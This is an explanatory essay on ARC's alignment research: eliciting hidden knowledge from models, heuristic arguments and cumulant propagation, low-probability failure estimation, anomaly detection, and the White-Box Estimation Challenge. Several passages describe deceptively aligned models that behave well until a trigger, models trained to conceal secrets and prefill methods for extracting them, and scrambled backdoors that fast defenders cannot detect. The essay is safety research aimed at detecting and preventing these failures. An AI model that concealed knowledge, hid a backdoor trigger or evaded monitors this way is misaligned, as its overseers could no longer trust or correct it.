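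The best method closed 92% of the gap when the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but only 40% on a set of science questions. Probes that read the later layers of a network sometimes tracked what the model was about to output, whether or not it was true. In Alice's contexts the truth and the model's output are identical, so the training data cannot determine which one a probe learns, as in the vault example. With one of the models, Mistral 7B, varying the prompt wording reduced the share of the gap that one method closed from 67% to zero, while the best method's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

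Mallen's models made errors but did not hide anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With such techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked on the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

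Reading the models' internal activity helped less, because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret at all, and its activity may then contain no trace of it. An earlier draft had also overstated how well these tools worked, because narrow training data had biased the secret-word model's activity towards the secret. The tools' advantage shrank once the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. The breaker looks for methods that succeed because of accidents like this, and the researchers found this one only because they had trained the models themselves. They added that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out inside a network and harder to extract.

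*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies concealment that researchers had not planted, using Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The team wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, with more than 1,500 facts as an answer key. Across ten replies to each question, one Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts. After further training on general honesty, with no examples about the censored topics, it gave 73%. When asked to judge its own answers as though another model had written them, a censored model detected its falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

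These are large gains, and the strongest prompting techniques also worked on much bigger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But no technique removed every false answer, so all of them would fail a worst-case standard. Casademunt and colleagues had also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so they knew that the models had the knowledge and could put it into words. Some of the best techniques seemed to work by disrupting the models' habit of concealment, not by making them more honest. For example, filling the prompt with unrelated earlier conversations helped noticeably. A direct translator would have to work even on a model that has no such habit and has simply learned to predict what people will believe.

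Researchers have also tried to train something closer to ARC's reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, which gives the persona direct access to the model's internal states. Training could still produce a human simulator, since the one in ARC's vault example has the same access and does not use it.

The training method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct link to the prize contest. Some contestants had suggested training a model on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, each with its own label, and then asking it to answer for an evaluator better than any in the series. ARC objected that the model could learn to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes and then behave unpredictably when given a label that belonged to no real evaluator.

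Harris and colleagues tested a version of this on one-digit sums. A model had to say whether a user's answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator gave in. Since s averaged 1, a model without access to s had nothing to gain on average by being honest. During training, the researchers gave the model a label for how suggestible each evaluator was. They then tested it with a label for a perfectly strict evaluator, which it had never seen. It approved 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without labels.

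That average covers nine training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Six learned to follow the label and three did not. By an average-case standard this is a promising first result, and a developer could discard the three bad runs because anyone can check a one-digit sum. If no person could check the answers, the developer would not know which runs to discard.

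## How would heuristic arguments replace testing?

ARC needed a precise idea of what a reason is to check whether a prediction arises for the usual reasons. Test results don't explain why a network behaved as it did. A formal proof about the network might, but ARC doubted that people could prove even simple properties of small models. Its researchers turned to heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from known structure and treats the rest as independent until someone shows otherwise. ARC hopes to use such arguments to explain a network's behaviour and to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in testing.

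### An estimate that a new fact can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* with twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one in ln N whole numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10,000, that is one in 9.2. Someone who knows of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime can presume that the two are independent and multiply their chances. This gives 1/ln² N, or about 1.2% near 10,000, so the hundred numbers after 10,000 should contain about 1.2 twin pairs.

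Further facts can then change the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Similar reasoning about divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the estimate, and after all known corrections it is about 30% above the original, at 1.6 pairs. The interval actually contains four pairs, which will sometimes happen by chance.

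A heuristic argument is more at risk from a connection that nobody has noticed than from bad luck, which its probabilities already allow for. For example, the reasoning that predicts infinitely many twin primes, x and x + 2, also predicts with probability 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A proof has to rule out every such connection, which is why proofs are so much harder to find. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and his co-authors estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal definition to guard against their own bias.

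An example from ARC shows how such an estimate differs from a sample average. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score, a tester might check 1,000 numbers at random. If 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, the sample average is (520 − 480)/1,000, or 0.04, and the tester assumes that the other billion numbers have a similar average.

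A mechanistic estimate instead presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's, so its first guess for the average is zero. Checking 1,000 scores changes only their part of the total, so the new estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The two methods check the same numbers and differ only in whether they divide the sum of the scores by 1,000 or by 2³⁰.

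In this case the mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth. Mathematicians have long known that the average tends to zero. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that a mathematician and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the total grows little faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as it would for coin tosses. That does not prove that the scores are independent, and ARC does not claim that anyone ever will.

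A mechanistic estimate can also be far worse than a sample. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and always outputs 1, but a crude heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. After 100 checks, a tester would guess an average of 1. The mechanistic estimate would change only for the 100 checked inputs, giving 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, until someone supplied an argument for why the output is always 1. ARC accepts this weakness because a deceptively aligned model, like the robot in the grid example, deliberately breaks the tester's assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones.

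Presuming independence can cause an estimate to miss a rare event. Christiano, Neyman and Xu imagined 15 balls on a frictionless pool table, all starting in the left half and moving in random directions. If one treats the balls as independent, the chance that most of them are on the left falls towards 50%, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially with time. But if every ball starts out moving almost exactly parallel to the centre line, and no two are in the same lane, they can go a long time without colliding or crossing the line. The probability of this is tiny, but it shrinks much more slowly, so it eventually accounts for most of the bias. An estimate of catastrophic risk could go wrong in the same way, by leaving out an unlikely arrangement that accounts for most of the risk.

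### Means, covariances and cumulants

One can apply the idea to a neural network by following the calculation from input to output and estimating the average of each intermediate value from the values before it. The simplest version, mean propagation, adds the averages of two values when the network adds the values, and multiplies the averages when the network multiplies them. The addition rule is exact, but the multiplication rule treats the two values as independent.

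Mean propagation can be wrong even on a small calculation. Let z be a random input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute u = z × z, then v = z × u, then t = z × v. The final value t is z⁴, which has a mean of 3. Mean propagation estimates 0 because it multiplies the means at each step, and the mean of z is 0.

Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, so the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, 1, so the average of u is 0 × 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct. The covariance of z and u is 0, so the average of v is 0, also correct. The last step needs the covariance of z and v. Since v is the product of z and u, this covariance depends on how z, z and u vary together. The method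 does not track three-way relationships, so it assumes there are none beyond the pairwise ones. Under that assumption, the covariance of z and v is the variance of z times the average of u, or 1, and the estimate for t is 1.

Cumulants extend this to larger groups. The first cumulant is the average, the second is the covariance, and the third measures what remains of a three-way relationship after the averages and covariances have accounted for their share:

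κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Here E[ ] means the average. Cumulant propagation carries these numbers forward too. Because u is z × z, the two copies of z inside u can pair with the two copies outside it in two ways. Each way contributes 1 × 1, so κ(z, z, u) = 2. Including this term raises the covariance of z and v from 1 to 3 and makes the estimate for t exact.

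| Step | Means only | With covariances | With third cumulants | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = z × z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v = z × u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t = z × v | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a real network, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a fixed curved function to each sum. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the average output. The sums add no new error, but the curved function does, because the cumulants of its output depend on input cumulants of every order and the method keeps only some of them.

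More accurate estimates take more computing time, because a layer of n neurons has n averages, about n² covariances and about n³ third cumulants. ARC has tried the method in practice on networks with random weights, where it keeps cumulants up to the highest order d for which n^d is below the number of samples a tester could run in the same time. With 1,000 neurons per layer and time for ten million samples, it would stop at covariances.

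A version that needs less computation tracks only the covariances that seem important and sets the others to zero. A heuristic argument is then a list of the pairs of values worth tracking, and two people can combine their arguments by merging their lists.

Setting untracked cumulants to zero can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 both for X with Y and for Y with Z. If the covariance of X with Z is untracked, the method treats it as 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, though a square cannot be negative. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives 0.42 instead. For higher-order cumulants, the three researchers knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown.

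"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and it should never contradict a known proof. Cumulant propagation fails only the requirement about proofs, but the paper identifies no method that meets all six.

Heuristic arguments also differ from proofs in that it matters who chooses them. Suppose three numbers are each either +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who selects which true facts to reveal can do this deliberately. Letting an opponent reply does not always help. Christiano and colleagues constructed a finite quantity for which two sides taking turns presenting arguments would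 drive the estimate towards infinity. They suspected that only badly behaved quantities have this problem, but said that if ordinary ones did too, it would call the whole project into question.

### Coincidences and surprise

ARC's approach depends on a conjecture called the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if something happens that a simple heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it, and an argument that pointed out the reason would correct the estimate. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs in one of 40,320 ways. If a long, randomly built circuit returned every input unchanged, one would presume that something in its layout caused this, such as a second half that undoes the first. For larger circuits, the chance of a coincidence soon becomes extremely small. Similarly, if a trained network's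 average output is very far from an estimate that works for random weights, ARC concludes that training has given the network some structure that can be found.

The evidence for the principle comes mainly from mathematics. In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took decades to explain why. Christiano, Neyman and Xu thought that a significant majority of well-studied patterns of this kind now have at least a heuristic explanation. They also thought that a proof of the principle might be impossible, since it would have to rule out grand coincidences everywhere. Even if the principle is true, the reason for a network's behaviour could be as complicated as the network itself. ARC allows for this and does not expect people to be able to read its explanations.

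ARC needed a way to distinguish useful explanations from worthless ones. Consider a logic circuit with eight input bits that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. One could "explain" this by checking every input, but each check would succeed for no apparent reason, so the explanation would be as surprising as the thing it explains. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out a method, surprise accounting, that measures this surprise in bits, where an event with a probability of one in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. An explanation's score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it, and lower is better.

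Without an explanation, each output looks like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. Checking every input removes the surprise but adds 256 bits of explanation, so the total is unchanged. An explanation that follows how the circuit's gates reuse the same inputs reduces the total to 23 bits.

This scoring suggests a way to estimate failure rates too low for testing to measure. Testers can establish by sampling that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses. They could then search for the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and work out how rare misbehaviour would be if that explanation were right. In the circuit example, the best explanation for why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs is probably the 23-bit one, which implies that it outputs TRUE on all of them.

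### Estimating how often a model fails

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how these estimates would fit into training. Developers build a catastrophe detector, which might be a group of AI systems that investigate a model's output and return 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They then search for a distribution of inputs that maximizes the detector's average score, while training the model to minimize that score. This is adversarial training, except that the adversary searches for a distribution of inputs rather than a single bad one.

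The detector's average output is hard to measure when catastrophes are rare, because random sampling will find none and training will have no examples to correct. Suppose, though, that the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, that each condition holds for one input in a million, and that an analysis of the network shows them to be independent. The chance that all three hold is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such an input by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total.

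The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Testers would not discover this from the three million runs unless they looked for the conditions together. ARC therefore wants an explanation of the network's structure, not just an assumption of independence.

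*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸ is worth estimating because a rare event can become common when circumstances change. Its example is a model that behaves well unless it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could give the model forged newspapers from 2032, but they do not know who will be president then, and a capable model could spot inconsistencies in them.

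With a good enough estimator, testers could fill in the president's name and other details of a fake newspaper at random instead of producing a convincing forgery. A few of the possible newspapers would be convincing by chance. The estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail, and infer from the weights that the model behaves badly when all three are active, even if nobody has seen an input that activates them all. Training could then remove that mechanism. An estimated average over a chosen distribution would thus help protect against particular bad inputs, provided that the distribution includes them. Someone still has to think of a suitable distribution, and Hilton acknowledged that adversarial training generally has the same limitation.

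### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC gave itself a benchmark for these estimates, the matching sampling principle (MSP). It is a conjecture that some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well as random sampling for the same computing cost. In ARC's main version, a network M with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and a remaining part x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The principle asserts that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π, of length at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε greater than 0:

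- G runs in at most a constant multiple of the time that it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over x, also averaged over contexts.
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what a tester could achieve with 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its error must be no larger than the typical error of a 10,000-run average. Without the context, the explanation could simply be the correct answer, written down in advance. An explanation as short as the weights is too short to list the answer for every possible context, so it has to contain something about how the network works.

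ARC believes this because of a version of the no-coincidence principle. Imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. A tester needs about 10,000 samples to notice the difference. If the difference arises because different gates reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include that fact, and no runs are necessary. If it arises because only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can list those bits and the estimator can check every combination.

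This example also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. With time for 512 runs, the estimator would check half the combinations, assume even odds for the rest, and do only slightly better than a random sample. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling, even on weights with little structure, will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

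The principle guarantees only that an explanation exists, and developers would still have to find it. ARC had already argued in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that once there is a formal way to score explanations, finding a good one becomes a search problem with an easily computed objective, though the search may still be hard. The "train and explain" version of the MSP addresses this search by asserting that for every training algorithm, which turns random seeds into weights, there is an explaining algorithm that turns the same seeds into explanations in time at most proportional to training time. The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and record structure as it appeared in the weights.

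The explaining algorithm may need to observe training, because cryptographers believe that a program's author can scramble its code until nobody can learn anything from it except what it does. If explaining took as long as training, developers would need twice the computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. The estimator does not check the explanations for accuracy. ARC thinks they are trustworthy because the explaining algorithm has tracked how the weights developed, so this version does not rely on arguments from an untrusted source.

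The main version is worst-case over networks, because it must hold for every setting of the weights, but average-case over contexts and inputs. The train-and-explain version covers every training algorithm but also averages the error over random seeds, so the estimate could still be poor for an unlucky training run.

A larger gap is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Without the third condition, the principle would be nearly empty, because random sampling already meets the other two on average. Banning randomness would not fill the gap, since a tester could pick inputs with a fixed formula that looks random and get much the same answer. ARC says its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. Their usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, for the network as a whole or for any part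 of it. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine closely, as in the prime-factor example, as long as it does not extrapolate from them.

The rule has an exception for the world outside the network. Analyzing a model's weights can't reveal how often people ask it for help with homework, so ARC would still use testing to learn the distribution of real inputs, though not to learn about the model. ARC justifies this by arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, while nothing has shaped the inputs to do so. This argument is easier to accept for ordinary users than for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause harm.

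### Checking why an output looks good

Even an accurate estimate only measures how often the detector reports a catastrophe. A model that understands more than its detector could produce harmful outputs that the detector accepts, just as the vault's AI could stage a scene for the cameras. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would look for outputs that look good but are produced in an unusual way.

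In the vault example, the Alignment Research Center would start with scenes in which nobody has tampered with the cameras and the predicted video keeps showing the diamond. It would look for an explanation of that regularity in the predictor's internal calculations. In human terms, the explanation might be that the diamond stays where it is unless something moves it, and that light from it reaches the camera. For each new plan, the Center would then test whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber is going to put up a screen with a picture of a diamond, the predicted video looks the same but the explanation no longer applies, so the system flags the plan.

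This removes a large part of what made ELK difficult. No reporter has to answer questions in ordinary language, so training cannot produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator, and nobody has to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. The method only has to determine whether the usual reason still applies. It could help with deceptive alignment in the same way, by flagging a model when its good behaviour on a new input has a different cause from its good behaviour in training. Mark Xu of ARC discussed this on AXRP in 2023. ARC formalised heuristic arguments partly to give "mechanistic anomaly" a mathematical definition.

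Some of the difficulty remains. The scenes used to find the explanation have to be free of tampering, because otherwise tampering would be part of the normal explanation. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center post also argued that in the typical important case, people will want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. A new plan for protecting the diamond would keep it safe in a new way, and a detector that flagged every novelty would reject that plan along with the robber's screen. A useful detector has to ignore differences that don't matter, and nobody has a general rule for identifying them.

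*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, 2025) tests simpler detectors, which do not use heuristic arguments, on models like Mallen's. The detectors use many different measures of how far a model's processing departs from what is normal in training. Some did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They might be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but they would fail a worst-case standard.

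ARC's own version is less developed than its work on estimation. In 2026, ARC described mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan that was "mostly on the back burner". One of its researchers wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work.

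## What has ARC shown so far, and is its standard still worst-case?

ARC has shown that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling on wide neural networks with random weights. It has made much less progress on trained networks, where its researchers can match sampling on one with 32 weights but not on one with 432. The matching sampling principle is a conjecture about every setting of the weights, and ARC has proved far less than that.

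### Wide networks with random weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest types of neural network. Each layer has n neurons, and each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, or zero if the sum is negative. The researchers drew all the weights at random and tried to estimate each network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Every random network has a different average, so an estimator has to use each network's own weights.

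Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations per layer, for a total of about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy in about n/ε² operations. The proof treats the number of layers as fixed and applies to sufficiently wide networks when ε² is at most about 1/n². It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total instead of the cut-off at zero, although the researchers expect they can extend it.

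The algorithm uses cumulant propagation and never runs the network. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. ARC had published the general method in 2022, but a simple version does not achieve this error rate. In a wide random network, two different neurons typically have a covariance of only about 1/√n, so the algorithm can safely drop many terms that involve different neurons. But a neuron's own variance does not shrink with width, and neither does the error from dropping terms in which the same neuron appears repeatedly, so the new algorithm calculates those terms separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this step and a related correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

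The factor of n comes from storing third and higher cumulants compactly. For 256 neurons, a full table of third cumulants has about 17 million entries, while a table of covariances has about 65,000 entries. The compact form grows with width only as fast as the covariance table.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion sample runs to establish the correct answers. With two hidden layers, it was around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, it was more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously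 optimised it for real hardware.

To test rare events, the researchers changed the network's last step to output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, sampling that many times gives worse estimates than always guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about 1 in 570,000, and it beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

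This is close to the one-in-a-million failure rate that would take millions of tests to observe. But the "failure" is a number crossing a threshold in an untrained network, and the estimate relies on the weights being random.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small network, with 8 neurons per layer, on such estimates to copy a random network with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggested this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only while the weights are random.

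In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so if ARC could correct its estimate after each training step, it would end up with an estimate for the trained network. In a trained network, a few high-order relationships between neurons can matter a great deal, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC does not yet have a rule for updating that advice, and expects this to be much harder than the first step. Even for random weights, it does not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when networks are very deep, or when they are narrow and the answer must be very precise.

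### Other random problems

ARC has also tried mechanistic estimates on random problems that do not involve a whole network. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers averages of a long product in which every factor depends on the same random input. One example starts with a random list of logical conditions on a set of true-or-false variables. Each factor is 1 if the variables satisfy its condition and 0 if they do not, so the average of the product is the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy every condition.

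The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. The intermediate result would soon become too complicated to store, so after each step the algorithm simplifies it, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. It can estimate which parts those are because it knows the distribution that the remaining factors come from. On this example and on a geometric one, ARC roughly matched or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. It was further from matching sampling on permanents, which are sums of products over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column of a grid.

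### Tiny trained networks

ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, and ARC's researchers consider it fully understood. The possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions, and in each region the network compares one number times a constant with the other number times another constant. In four regions the comparison is always correct. In the other two, the constants agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only when the two numbers are almost equal. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Their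 calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network. Their analysis also let them build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

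They could not do this for a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, for example, and another tracks the largest number with one recent entry left out. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle. They could not check the regions one by one either, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC has set matching sampling on this network as an open challenge, and would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

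ARC also reported progress in 2025 on trained two-layer networks. But language models have billions of weights and can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC considers fully understanding these tiny networks practically a prerequisite for understanding a language model.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC opened the random-network problem to outsiders. It acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and said it was very confident that others could improve them. It strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but it let contestants use any method, including sampling, and have language models write their code.

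AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, gives each entry the weights of random networks and a budget of operations per network. The score is the squared error in the entry's estimates of the last layer's average outputs, multiplied by the share of the budget the entry uses, with a set minimum for that share. Lower scores are better. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first main round offered $50,000 in prizes and the second $100,000. Network size changed from round to round.

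| Networks | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Layers ÷ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test by Wu and colleagues | 4 | 256 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 8 | 256 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 |

Mechanistic methods did poorly in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, contestant skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, spread so evenly around a sphere that averaging any polynomial up to degree five over them gives its exact average over the sphere. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Although its inputs are not random, the method still relies on the network behaving elsewhere as it does on those inputs, so it is not mechanistic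 by ARC's usual rule.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries. One of the best, by Team Puffi, used a similar set of fixed inputs and scored about seven times better than plain sampling. It also used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the result, which cut the final error by 17.6%. The team's purely mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than the third-order algorithm of Wu and colleagues, but almost eight times the error of the fixed inputs.

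This survey covers only part of the field, since most high-scoring contestants published nothing. The final rescoring also removed two entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

An earlier edition of *A technique census of Phase 1* says depth causes trouble because each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages. Later layers neither reduce nor magnify that error, so the errors accumulate across all 32 layers. In one contestant's tests, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

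For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of a method of order K is at most proportional to (layers ÷ neurons)ᴷ. For a third-order method, this bound is 512 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. Phase 2 results are consistent with an improvement. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported a public rank of about tenth with a version of ARC's third-order method that used a quarter of the budget.

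Cumulant methods work on some network shapes but not others. The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for every architecture, including the deep networks in Phase 1, where jamesrahenry concluded that cumulant methods could not compete. A better mechanistic method may exist for deep networks, but the contest has not yet provided clear evidence of one.

These scores all come from public leaderboards. AIcrowd bases the score prizes on a further run with networks that no contestant has seen. Other prizes go to the best algorithmic ideas, and ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

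### Typical weights and all possible weights

The theorem by Wu and colleagues limits the squared error averaged over random weights, so the estimate could still be far off for some networks. If the average squared error is ε², as many as 1% of networks could have a squared error of 100ε². A random network probably isn't one of them, but training searches for unusual weights that make the network good at something, rather than choosing weights at random.

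ARC's average-case MSP is a claim about typical random instances. In this version, the estimator does not need to be given an explanation, because random weights have no structure to explain. ARC has not proved the main version, which also covers weights produced by training or chosen by an adversary.

One of ARC's results on random products falls between the two. It applies to functions that are sums of a small number of simple terms. An adversary can choose coefficients of any size for these terms, but their signs must be random.

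ARC's current idea for getting from the average case to the worst case is to describe any trained network as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. For example, no short program can reproduce a long string of coin tosses exactly, but "it's random" covers everything important about the string. The description of a trained network would have to capture what training added and treat the rest as random.

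A very short program can completely describe AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, because the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. But using that program means repeating the training, so ARC suggests that an explanation might need to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. ARC says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and one of its researchers wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

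ARC still describes its theoretical methodology as worst-case, but it no longer rejects every algorithm that has a counterexample. Under the rules of the 2021 game, a breaker would have rejected the 2026 algorithm by naming any trained network on which it fails. ARC keeps the algorithm as a first step towards one that would have to handle trained networks too. ARC also now makes progress partly by improving scores on well-defined benchmarks, and the contest was an experiment in getting language models to do this. The worst-case standard applies to the conjecture ARC is working towards, while its individual results meet an average-case standard.

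### Why finished weights may not be enough

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not guarantee a method that works on every finished network, because most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled to hide how it works. Someone could build a network that behaves well except on one secret input, then scramble its weights so that nobody could find the exception by studying them.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turned this into a game. An attacker starts with a program and a randomly chosen input, called the trigger, and makes a second program that gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer on almost every other input. A defender receives the second program and an input, and has to tell whether that input is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing time can succeed against programs of limited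 size, provided the two programs disagree rarely enough. But under the cryptographers' assumption, no fast defender can succeed against all such programs.

This is a serious problem for a worst-case standard that covers every setting of the weights. Like the attacker's program, a deceptively aligned model could misbehave only on an input that signals a real opportunity. If its weights were scrambled well enough, a fast method could not recognise that input when it arrived.

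The main version of the matching sampling principle could still be true, because it requires only that an explanation exist. The attacker knows the trigger and could write it down. The argument rules out a fast algorithm that always finds the explanation from the weights alone.

ARC wants its explaining algorithm to run alongside training because someone who saw the attacker choose the trigger and scramble the program would know what to look for. ARC believes that watching training is necessary for any method that has to withstand an adversary.

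A skeptic could reply that gradient descent is not designed to hide anything, so real networks may be much easier to analyse than scrambled programs. That may well be true, and someone with an average-case standard could rely on it, but ARC would rather not. ARC's approach would need access to the whole training process, so it could not certify a model downloaded without a record of how it was trained.

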